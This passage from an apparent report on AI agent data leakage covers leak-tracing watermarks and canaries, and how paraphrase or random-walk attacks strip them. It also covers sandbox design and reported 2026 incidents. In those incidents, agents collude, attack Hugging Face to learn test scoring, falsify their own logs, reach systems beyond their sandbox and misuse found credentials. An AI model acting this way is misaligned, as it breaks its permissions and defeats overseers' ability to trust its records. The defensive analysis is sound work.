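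Part of this length bought protection that nobody needed. With ten colluders, the original settings kept the chance of missing all of them below one in 10¹⁵. Blayer and Tassa point out that accusing an innocent person is much worse than missing a pirate, who will probably leak again. Later proofs relaxed this requirement and tightened the estimates:

| Analysis | Constant in place of 100 | Proved for ten colluders? | Bits in the example above |
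|---|---|---|---|
| Tardos | 100 | Yes | 140,000 |
| Blayer and Tassa | 85 | Yes | 119,000 |
| Škorić and colleagues | Slightly above 39.5 | Only as groups grow large | Not applicable |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | 23.79 | Yes | About 32,900 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | 4.93 | Only as groups grow large | Not applicable |

In Blayer and Tassa's simulations, a constant below 8 was usually enough in practice.

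No scheme can go much lower. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) gives the minimum constant as 2 for large groups, while Laarhoven and de Weger give it as 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. The two figures agree if the smaller one belongs with a base-2 logarithm, because 2 ln 2 × log₂ x = 2 ln x. *Capacities and Capacity-Achieving Decoders for Various Fingerprinting Games* (Laarhoven, 2014) describes scoring methods whose code lengths approach the theoretical minimum as groups grow.

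A larger audience also requires a smaller ε, because ε is the chance of accusing one particular innocent person. With a million recipients and an ε of one in a million, each leak could lead to one false accusation on average. To keep the chance of any false accusation below one in a thousand, the owner has to set ε to one in a billion, and Tardos's original formula then gives a code length of 210,000 bits.

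Even two colluders are hard to catch from a single film. With a million users, a one-in-a-thousand chance of accusing anyone innocent, and a 50% chance of missing both colluders, Laarhoven and de Weger's constant falls to 10.89 and the code needs about 900 bits. At seven bits per minute, that takes about 129 minutes of video.

Agents make it easier to collect differently marked copies, and each copy counts as a colluder even if one person holds them all. Suppose a company marks its screens differently for each session, and its agents open the same page in 50 sessions. Malicious text that works in all of them could give an attacker 50 marked copies. A code that resists 50 colluders must be 25 times as long as one that resists ten, and a page of customer data has far less room for it than a film.

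### Marks that survive a photograph of the screen

A company can add a faint mark identifying the user, session and time to everything it displays. A screenshot copies the mark along with the page. The mark is harder to read in a photograph of the screen, because the camera tilts and blurs the picture, shifts its colours and often adds moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when the camera's pixel grid overlaps the screen's.

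Screen-shooting-resilient watermarks survive being photographed from a screen. Recent designs typically train two neural networks together. One hides a string of bits in an image, and the other is trained to recover the bits after software has distorted the image as a camera would. During training, the first network learns to put the bits into patterns that survive the distortion.

Matthew Tancik and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published StegaStamp in 2020. It hides 100 bits in an image, of which 56 carry the message and most of the rest help correct errors. Across 1,890 photographs of printed and displayed images, it recovered 98.7% of the bits on average. Fifty-six bits are enough to give every session a company runs its own number. But StegaStamp hides its pattern in the texture of photographs, and a white page of text has much less texture.

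Some marks fail after much milder changes than photography. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, tested a mark that an image generator builds into the random values it turns into a picture. Cropping and resizing the picture flipped about half of the hidden bits and consistently erased the mark, although the picture looked intact.

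Changing half the bits is also a theoretical limit. If every bit has a one-half chance of flipping, the marked sequence becomes random, and a detector that accepted random sequences would accuse innocent people. Francati and colleagues proved that no mark of this general kind can survive independent changes to more than half of its bits, or to more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of its symbols if each symbol has *q* possible values. A harness that shrinks every screenshot may cause such changes even if nobody intends to remove the mark, so a company should test its screen marks at the sizes its agents use.

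Screen marks would have suited the PixelLeak images, which coding agents uploaded as pictures. They don't help when an agent reads a page and types out the text. If two sessions show the same account number with different marks, an agent that can read both pages types the same ten digits from either one, so the full number leaks without the mark.

### Marks in the wording

An owner can instead vary the text itself. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once caught a leaker by sending employees seemingly identical emails with one or two spaces between sentences, in a different pattern for each person. Such a mark survives copying and pasting but disappears if somebody retypes the message with ordinary spacing.

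A watermark based on word choice, such as "big" in one recipient's copy and "large" in another's, survives retyping. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that edits of this kind typically carry one or two bits per sentence. At that rate, a mark that distinguishes a million recipients needs 10 to 20 sentences, and more if it must withstand errors or collusion.

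Language models can hide a stronger signal by rewriting the whole text. In one common method, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the model's vocabulary into a green half and a red half, with a new division at every step. The model favours green tokens as it writes. Someone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens, while other readers notice nothing. If *K* of *N* tokens are green, the chance of finding at least that many in unmarked text is

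P(X ≥ K), where X ~ Binomial(N, ½)

The chance that the wrong key would make at least 65 out of 100 tokens green is about 0.2%. If a company has given each of its 1,000 employees a different key, nearly two innocent employees would match on average. To reduce the chance to one in a million per employee, the company would need roughly 250 tokens with the same share of green ones.

Fernandez and colleagues found that rewriting with a watermark works well for books and encyclopedia articles, where a sentence can take many forms. It works less well for computer code, because most changes would break the program. The method that did best with ordinary sampling gives each possible token *v* a secret number R_v between 0 and 1 and chooses the token with the highest value of

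R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the probability that the model assigns to that token. If several tokens are about equally likely, the secret numbers decide between them and leave a trace. If one token is almost certain, it wins whatever the numbers are, so the choice reveals nothing about the key.

A password, diagnosis or account number has only one or very few correct forms, so an owner can mark the sentences around it but can't mark the secret itself without making it false.

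### What paraphrase does to the mark

Watermarks that depend on preceding tokens are fragile because changing one word also affects the mark on the words after it. Even minor rewording can erase them, according to *SimKey* (2025), which proposes deriving the key from the meaning of the earlier text instead.

With a green-list mark that uses the two preceding tokens, a token reliably keeps its colour only if it and both of its predecessors are unchanged. If an agent replaces 30% of the tokens at random, about 0.7³, or 34%, of the tokens meet that condition, and each of the rest has an even chance of being green. A text that was 65% green drops to about 55%, and the owner then needs around eight and a half times as much of it for equally strong evidence. But a summary leaves the owner with less text and fewer of the original words.

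Gleichauf and Geer wrote in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models* (2024) that text watermarks become harder to detect in passages shorter than about 1,000 words. They also objected that watermarks can fail silently. An owner who finds no mark in a leaked text can't tell whether someone removed it or it was never there.

Newer methods are better at detecting marked text that the leaker has mixed with other text but not rewritten. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) searches a document for marked passages instead of scoring it as a whole. It still detected the mark with high confidence after the researchers diluted the marked text tenfold, which would help if an agent pasted one marked paragraph into a long email. They also found that training a model on marked text leaves a detectable trace in the model, so an owner might learn that someone had trained a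 model on a leaked text.

A leaker can also paraphrase the text before training a model on it. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, tried to get around this by marking a model's habits instead of its words. They had one model end its answers with a follow-up question and trained a smaller model on those answers. The smaller model then ended 99.6% of its answers with a question mark, compared with 5.1% for a model trained on ordinary answers. But they paraphrased only the users' requests and left rewriting the answers for later work, so they haven't shown that the habit survives if a leaker deletes the questions.

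### Watermarks in the Sand

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether any watermark on AI-generated content could withstand a determined attacker. They call a mark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the content significantly worse. A weak mark only has to survive specified changes, such as small edits. They proved that strong marks are impossible under two assumptions:

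- The attacker can judge quality. Given a request *x* and an answer *y*, the attacker can calculate a score Q(x, y) for how well the answer meets the request.
- The attacker can make random small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Enough of these changes must also be able to lead from any good answer to any other within a practical number of steps.

The attack is a random walk. The attacker changes a few words, keeps the new version *y′* if Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y), discards it otherwise, and repeats. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on where the walk began, so it has no connection to the secret key and the detector is no more likely to flag it than unmarked text. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or which watermarking method was used.

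Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks. It lowered the average detection scores from 3.5–8.2 standard deviations above normal to 0.7–1.6, below the usual detection threshold of 1.645. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the altered versions.

The main reply, *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025), disputes whether real attackers meet the two assumptions. Its experiments ran the walk on three watermarks with seven ways of changing text, for up to 1,000 steps. In all 4,555 tests, language models could still tell which of two starting texts a result had come from, so the walk had not reached the point the proof requires. Automatic quality judges were also unreliable. The best one, a specially trained GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 0.77.

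The attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time on average. People judged most of the successful results to be worse than the originals, and the success rate fell to 10.5% when only those that kept their quality were counted. Success rates varied widely. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the watermarks in 74.7% of cases, and did so without reducing quality in an estimated 48.6% of cases.

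These results don't refute the theorem, which applies only if its assumptions hold. Harel-Canada and colleagues also used few human reviewers and models that are now old. They acknowledged that better judges could make the attack work, and Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved.

Neither paper describes a leak very well. The random walk only has to produce an equally good answer, which may say something different. That suits a student who wants an unmarked essay, but a leaker has to keep the facts. A score that accepted only texts with the same facts would leave the walk fewer texts to move through and might block it altogether.

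However, both papers assume an attacker too weak to write a good answer alone. An agent running on a frontier model doesn't have this limitation. It can take the facts from a marked page, ignore the wording and write a new text in one step. If the new text depends only on the facts, and every recipient got the same facts, it contains no evidence of whose copy the agent read. An agent might still repeat distinctive phrases by accident, so a marked text could expose a careless leak, but it is unlikely to expose an agent that is trying to hide one.

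### False records and credentials

A mark can survive a summary if it is one of the facts being summarized. Companies that rent out mailing lists have long added invented people whose mail goes to the company, so they can tell if a customer uses the list without permission. Security engineers call such a planted item a canary. It may be a false record or a credential that gives access to nothing, and using it triggers an alarm.

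A company could add an invented customer to the records an agent sees, with a working email address that appears nowhere else. If a message arrives at that address, somebody has taken the data. The agent can translate the record, summarise it or encode it in clicks, but the address must come out intact for anyone to use it. If every session gets a different address, the message also identifies the session. A random address easily holds the 20 bits needed to distinguish a million sessions.

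In 2013, Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed a similar trap for stolen passwords, called honeywords. A website stores each user's real password among, say, 19 false ones, and a separate computer records which is real. A thief who steals the list and can't tell them apart has a 95% chance of trying a false one first, which sets off an alarm.

Canaries are much better at detecting bulk theft than a single leaked record. Suppose that 1% of the records in a customer database are false and an attacker takes *k* records at random. The chance of taking at least one canary is

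1 − 0.99ᵏ

which is 95% for 300 records but only 1% for one. An agent that reveals one real customer's diagnosis will almost certainly not trigger anything. Neither will a thief who reads the stolen records without writing to anyone or trying to log in.

Canaries are also vulnerable to collusion, because anyone who compares the same customer list from two sessions will see that each contains a person missing from the other. Giving several sessions the same canaries in different combinations would make the canaries harder to identify, for the same reason that Tardos codes work, but would require more false records.

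The false records can also interfere with legitimate work. An agent that counts customers will get the wrong total, and one that sends them a newsletter will set off the alarm. The company has to remove the false records from results or make them irrelevant to the task. A credential in a file that the agent has no reason to open causes less trouble. It also gives an earlier warning, because any attempt to use it suggests that the agent or someone steering it has gone beyond the task.

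Sometimes a company can trace a leak without marking its records. If it logs which sessions displayed each customer's record, and only three displayed the one that leaked, it has three sessions to investigate. Paraphrasing the leaked text doesn't remove this evidence, because the logs don't depend on the text's form. Showing fewer records in each session makes the evidence stronger and also limits the damage from a leak.

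### When the leaker is software

A film studio can trace a leaked screener to a person who agreed to keep it private, but a company that traces a leak to an agent finds only a session. The company's records can show who started the session, what was on the screen and what the agent did, but they may not reveal anyone who meant to leak anything. In a prompt injection, the employee who started the session and the company are both victims. The outsider who wrote the malicious text never received a marked copy from the company, so a watermark can't identify them. A canary is slightly more useful because the thief may reveal their network address by using it.

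Tardos codes limit the chance of falsely accusing someone whose copy wasn't used in the leak. But they don't show whether the person who received a leaked copy is to blame, so an accurate mark could make an innocent employee look guilty.

Tracing a leak can still deter the operator. If a contract or a privacy law makes the company liable for what its agents reveal, proof that a leak came from its system gives the company a reason to restrict what those agents can see and send. This works only on companies that a court or regulator can reach. An anonymous attacker has little to fear, and the threat of a fine or a lost career doesn't apply to an agent.

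Film studios could also tolerate a delay in catching pirates. Blayer and Tassa consider a scheme acceptable even if it misses the pirates three times out of four, because the studio would still catch one after four leaks on average. Catching the leaker that late does not help a customer whose medical record was in the first leak.

Tracing is more useful for repair. Once the company knows which session leaked, it can find the text that misled the agent, warn the affected customer, cancel exposed passwords and search for the same text in other sessions. Every copy of an agent shares the same model and usually the same harness, so one correction can protect them all.

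## Sandboxing capable models that use a screen

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, so it acts earlier than leak tracing, which helps only once the damage has begun. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats the risk of using an agent as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic argues that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with every permission an agent receives. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year before publishing this in May 2026.

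### The layers of a sandbox

Developers usually run the agent's desktop in a virtual machine or a container. A container is lighter but shares the host's operating system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. Willison (2026) notes that Claude.ai uses gVisor, which reduces this risk by handling most of a program's system calls itself instead of passing them to the host kernel. Developers then restrict file and network access, give the agent its own accounts, and delete each session after the task.

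| Layer | What it restricts | Effect on information the agent has already seen |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine or container | Access to the real computer | None, if the agent can still send data out |
| File limits | Which files the agent can open or change | Can stop it from leaving a copy in a shared folder |
| Network limits | Which servers it can contact | Can stop leaks to other servers, but not through the permitted ones |
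| Separate accounts | What it sees after logging in and what its clicks can do | Can stop it from sending or publishing anything in the user's name |
| Disposable sessions | How long files, logins and notes last | Deletes copies inside the sandbox, but can't recall anything the agent has sent |

Network limits matter most after the agent has seen a secret, because they restrict how data can leave the sandbox. They often consist of a list of permitted servers, which controls where data goes but not what the agent does on those servers. If the list includes GitHub so that an agent can download software, the agent may also be able to upload screenshots there, as the coding agents in PixelLeak did. Agents in separate sandboxes can also pass data to each other through anything they share, even a calendar.

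With a commercial model, the sandbox usually contains the desktop but not the model. The harness sends every screenshot to the model's developer, so even a desktop without internet access has one route to the outside. Deleting the virtual machine doesn't delete the developer's copies. The developer's storage rules and the customer's contract determine how long those copies are kept.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, recommends running the model in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. It also advises against giving the model access to sensitive data such as login details. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". When an agent works from screen pixels, a password enters the sandbox as soon as a window displays it, even if it is stored on another computer.

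InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes Anthropic's preference for limits that software enforces the same way every time, instead of relying only on permission prompts or the model's own restraint. People who approve dozens of requests a day easily stop reading them. Fixed limits can still be wrong, and Anthropic had to revise its designs after failures at the boundaries between trusted and untrusted components and along egress paths it had permitted.

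### Is a screen a narrower boundary?

An agent restricted to screenshots and input events has few technical ways into the machine. The harness needs to accept only a handful of commands, such as click, type, scroll and wait, and a developer can check such a small program thoroughly. The agent can't contact a server directly, open a file without going through a program on the desktop, or measure time as precisely as Pixnapping requires. It also takes only one action every few seconds, so it can try far fewer things than a program could.

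These advantages largely disappear if a program on the desktop lets the agent run code. An agent that opens a terminal can type the same commands that the developer blocked it from sending directly. A browser's developer console or a spreadsheet's macros can have a similar effect. The boundary stays narrow only if the developer removes or locks such programs, as shops do on public touchscreens. Doing so makes the agent less useful for many jobs, especially programming.

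Rules that restrict an agent's actions also have little information to work with when the agent only clicks, because coordinates don't reveal what a click will do. Chen and colleagues describe the choice between clicks and commands or API calls as a trade-off. Clicks work in almost any program but are hard to interpret. Commands and API calls are often easier to audit, but a single one can have far more authority over files, networks or programs.

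A click's meaning often becomes clear in the network request it causes, and COBRA applies its checks there. The server can also check the request. If the agent's account can only read records, the server will refuse to delete one, whatever led the agent to click "Delete". An operator can therefore keep the narrow interface and enforce rules through account permissions and network checks. Programs that do everything on the local machine send no such requests, so they can't be checked this way.

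Restricting an agent to pixels gives the machine some protection from the agent, but it tends to expose more private data than an API would. A program that requests an order's status through an API can receive a single word. An agent that looks up the same status on a web page also receives the customer's name, address and earlier orders if the page shows them.

### How isolation held in 2026

Most of the year's public evidence comes from cybersecurity tests, in which agents worked largely through typed commands. This evidence applies more to sandboxes in general than to sandboxes for agents that use a screen.

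The largest failure occurred at OpenAI in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes what three outside researchers found during six days on the company's premises. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test whether they could exploit software flaws, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

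Many of these agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. They shared what they learned, which let them reach milestones that no agent could have reached alone. An operator therefore can't estimate the risk from a thousand agents that can communicate by testing one and multiplying, because each agent can use what the others discover.

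The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, the agents had succeeded in some places, always on a small scale. A developer therefore needs a record that the agent can't edit. The analog hole helps the defender here, because the host of a virtual machine can save the display and every input event without relying on anything inside the machine. An agent that remains confined can't alter that recording, though it could still try to make the screen misleading.

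METR had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, and the data missed a small part of the activity. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. The incident is therefore weak evidence about released products, but much stronger evidence about a developer's own sandboxes, which have to contain such prototypes.

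Detection also failed. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts that a team at OpenAI noticed an agent posting to a message board in late May but did nothing. The company acted in early July, after the agents' traffic caused a crash. In September, OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model after catching an agent in contact with an outside chatbot.

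OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, which the first search had missed. In all four, the test's instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare, though in many of those runs the model may have had no opportunity to gain unauthorised access.

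A sandbox can also have internet access by design, as it did when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge. Allowing access was the institute's standard practice at the time, but it has since changed that practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In another case, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, which Anthropic rated low in severity.

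Newer models are less likely to exploit a weak sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also remarked more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

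*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic now tests models for sandbox escape before releasing them. Siren gives the model a routine task in a flawed sandbox and places something useful outside it. A hardened outer sandbox protects real systems, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. The task may stress urgency but never permits the model to leave the flawed sandbox.

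The Siren test measures reaching outside the sandbox separately from misusing what is there. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the newest models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%. These misuse rates include only use without a reasonable justification, so they aren't comparable with the 3.1% and 39% above. Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models do better.

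Models reached outside their sandbox 68% to 96% less often when they were told what the sandbox was, what they may not reach, and that they should stop and report when they lacked permission. Anthropic also tried checking each action before it ran and giving models a tool for reporting flaws. 杨 reports that with all three measures, misuse fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warns that these rates don't represent the risk in real use and that the measures don't replace repairing the sandbox.

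Clear instructions are cheap, and a company with an honest but overeager agent should give them. They offer less assurance to a developer who suspects that a model behaves well only while it expects to be watched. Low rates also add up across many runs. If a model used outside files in 3.1% of runs, independently each time, the chance that it would do so at least once in 100 runs is

1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

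Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting, so the figure for ordinary work should be much lower. But a developer that runs thousands of agents can't rely on their restraint alone. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports that researchers warn better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### The person who reads the output

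Even a sandbox with no network connection has to deliver its results to somebody. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity* (2010) that an AI system must have some effect on people to be useful to them, so a perfectly leakproof system would be pointless.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines a very restricted design, an "oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because its answers could manipulate the people who read them. A reader can do things that the sandbox prevents the model from doing, such as changing a network setting. The paper also discusses resetting the oracle after each question so that it can't build a plan over many conversations.

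*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, discusses the risks of testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A careful developer would test such a system before using it, but the test itself may be unsafe. The system could have reasons to tamper with the test, copy itself to the internet or persuade its operators to do something dangerous.

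The best-known evidence that an AI could persuade people to release it is weak. Starting in 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers, who tried not to let it out. By Yudkowsky's account, the volunteers released the AI in three of five games, but the transcripts remain secret. A game with volunteers also doesn't show how engineers would guard a real system. In the OpenAI incident, the agents reached one another without persuading anybody, which suggests that technical flaws are currently the more urgent problem.

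A person who reads an agent's output can open a route out of the sandbox without believing anything dramatic. An engineer may copy a command from the agent's answer and run it on a computer outside the sandbox. An employee may click a link in the agent's report, and if the link's address contains a customer's phone number, the click sends the number to whoever runs the website. An outsider could use prompt injection to make the agent write such a command or link, even if the model has no aims of its own. As developers close the technical routes, routes through people will make up more of the remaining risk.

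*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes two ways to limit an oracle's influence. One is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers. The answers to twenty questions with four options each carry at most 40 bits, which is far too little for a persuasive letter but enough for two six-digit codes. The limit does not restrict how much harm one wrong answer can do. For example, a wrong choice of "safe to install" could put a dangerous program on every computer in a company.

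The other design, a counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for manipulation. Software hides a random share of the answers from everyone and later checks them against what happened. Only these hidden answers earn the oracle a reward, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. The design suits a forecast of next week's sales, which software can check automatically, but not a reply to a complaint. It also assumes that training gives the system no goal beyond the reward.

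A person who supervises a pixel-level agent by watching its screen receives far more than an oracle's answer, because the agent can fill the screen with text and pictures. A developer could instead have software outside the sandbox report a few fixed facts, such as which servers the agent contacted and how many files it changed. People would watch the recording only when something looked wrong. The person who reads the output also shouldn't be able to loosen the sandbox alone. Both precautions slow the work, and a reviewer who sees only those facts will miss problems that would be obvious on the screen.

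### What a messaging app can do

The maker of a messaging app doesn't control the assistant, its network or its sessions, so its main defence is to show less on screen. Besides setting a flag to block screen capture, it can leave message text out of notifications and display a conversation only after the user opens it. Users then have to open the app to learn whether a message is urgent, and their assistants can't summarise it.

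If messages disappear after a set time, later screenshots can't capture them, but the user loses that history too. Their disappearance doesn't remove them from an assistant that has already captured them. Fake messages would be useful only in the maker's own tests.

The user has more options than the maker. The user can run the assistant in a separate account or on a virtual machine where the messaging app isn't installed, which keeps the assistant away from conversations on that machine. But the assistant then can't find the address a friend sent yesterday unless the user copies it over.

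### What a company can do

A company whose agent answers complaints can show it one customer's record at a time, without card numbers or unrelated notes. The agent may miss that two complaints come from the same household, or that the same fault affects hundreds of people. The company can leave finding such connections to a separate program that receives only totals.

Synthetic data, meaning invented records that resemble real ones, lets the company test a new agent without exposing anyone's personal information. But the agent still needs a customer's real complaint in order to answer it. Invented records also tend to be too tidy. They may lack the misspelled names and decades-old accounts that confuse an agent in practice, so a successful test can make the company overconfident.

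The order of steps matters as well. Suppose the agent needs public information, such as a manufacturer's repair instructions, and a private customer record. The harness can let it read the instructions first, then close every network route except the one for the reply, and only then display the record. If the secret *S* first appears on the screen at step *s*, and the agent had no earlier source for it, then

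I(S; A₁, …, Aₛ₋₁) = 0

where A₁ to Aₛ₋₁ are the agent's actions before that step. They can't reveal the secret, so the company has to control only the actions that follow. A web page read earlier may have planted malicious instructions, but the agent can no longer send the record to the page's owner, unless the permitted reply also reaches that person.

The drawback is that the agent can't look anything up after reading the record. For example, it needs the tracking number from the record to check a parcel on a courier's website, so the company's software would have to supply only that number before the agent reads the record. Tasks that can't be split this way need an open connection to a particular site, and the company has to accept whatever the agent could reveal there.

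A fresh session for each customer limits how many people one successful attack can harm. Suppose a company handles *n* complaints, each of which has a probability *p* of containing an attack that succeeds, and each session covers *m* customers. If a misled agent can reveal everything its session displays, the expected number of other customers it exposes is at most

np(m − 1)

If an agent handles 100,000 complaints in sessions of 50 customers each, and one complaint in 10,000 carries a successful attack, the 10 attacks could expose the records of 490 other customers. With one customer per session, that number falls to zero, provided the agent can't open other customers' records. If starting a virtual machine takes 20 seconds, separate sessions need about 556 hours of machine time for startup instead of 11. The agent also has no record of what a customer told it in earlier sessions. A saved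 summary would restore that knowledge, but it could also carry malicious text into the next session.

The company should replace passwords and keys once an agent has seen them. A covert channel that carries one bit every ten seconds can leak at most 180 bits of a 256-bit key in half an hour. If the company replaces the key by then, the attacker still has at least 76 bits to guess, and the old key no longer works. Replacing keys doesn't protect against a faster route such as email, and doing it often can interrupt other programs that use them. The company can't replace facts such as a date of birth, so it has to keep them off the screen or restrict where they can be sent.

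### What a developer testing a model can do

A developer who distrusts the model should start with synthetic data. If the company and its customers are invented, the agent can read every screen without learning a real secret, and a fake password can also serve as a canary. But synthetic data makes the test less realistic. A model that recognises an artificial setting may behave differently, and the tests of Mythos 5.2 suggest this is already a practical problem. Adding real records would make the test more convincing, but it would also give the model real information to leak.

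Developers should close the sandbox's outbound network access before the model starts, and verify from inside the sandbox that it is closed. An ordinary program can first try to reach the internet, and the harness can block the model's launch if any attempt succeeds. This check might have caught the configuration error behind Anthropic's four incidents, but it can't find a route that nobody thought to try. Closing the network also rules out testing how an agent handles live websites. Developers can run some of these tests on local copies of the sites, but the copies take work to build and soon go out of date.

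The sandbox is software with flaws, and models are increasingly good at finding them. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in an Anthropic benchmark. A developer therefore has reason to put one sandbox inside another of a different design, and to keep real credentials and valuable systems off the surrounding network. Extra layers make tests slower and harder to repair, and layers that depend on the same component can fail together.

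After each run, the developer can save the recording outside the machine, then destroy the machine and rebuild it from a clean copy. The developer should also revoke any credentials the test needed at the same time. Rebuilding prevents a model from leaving notes in the sandbox for its successors, but the developer then learns little about how the model would behave over weeks of work with a memory. Studying that requires a sandbox that lasts as long as the experiment and contains no real secrets.
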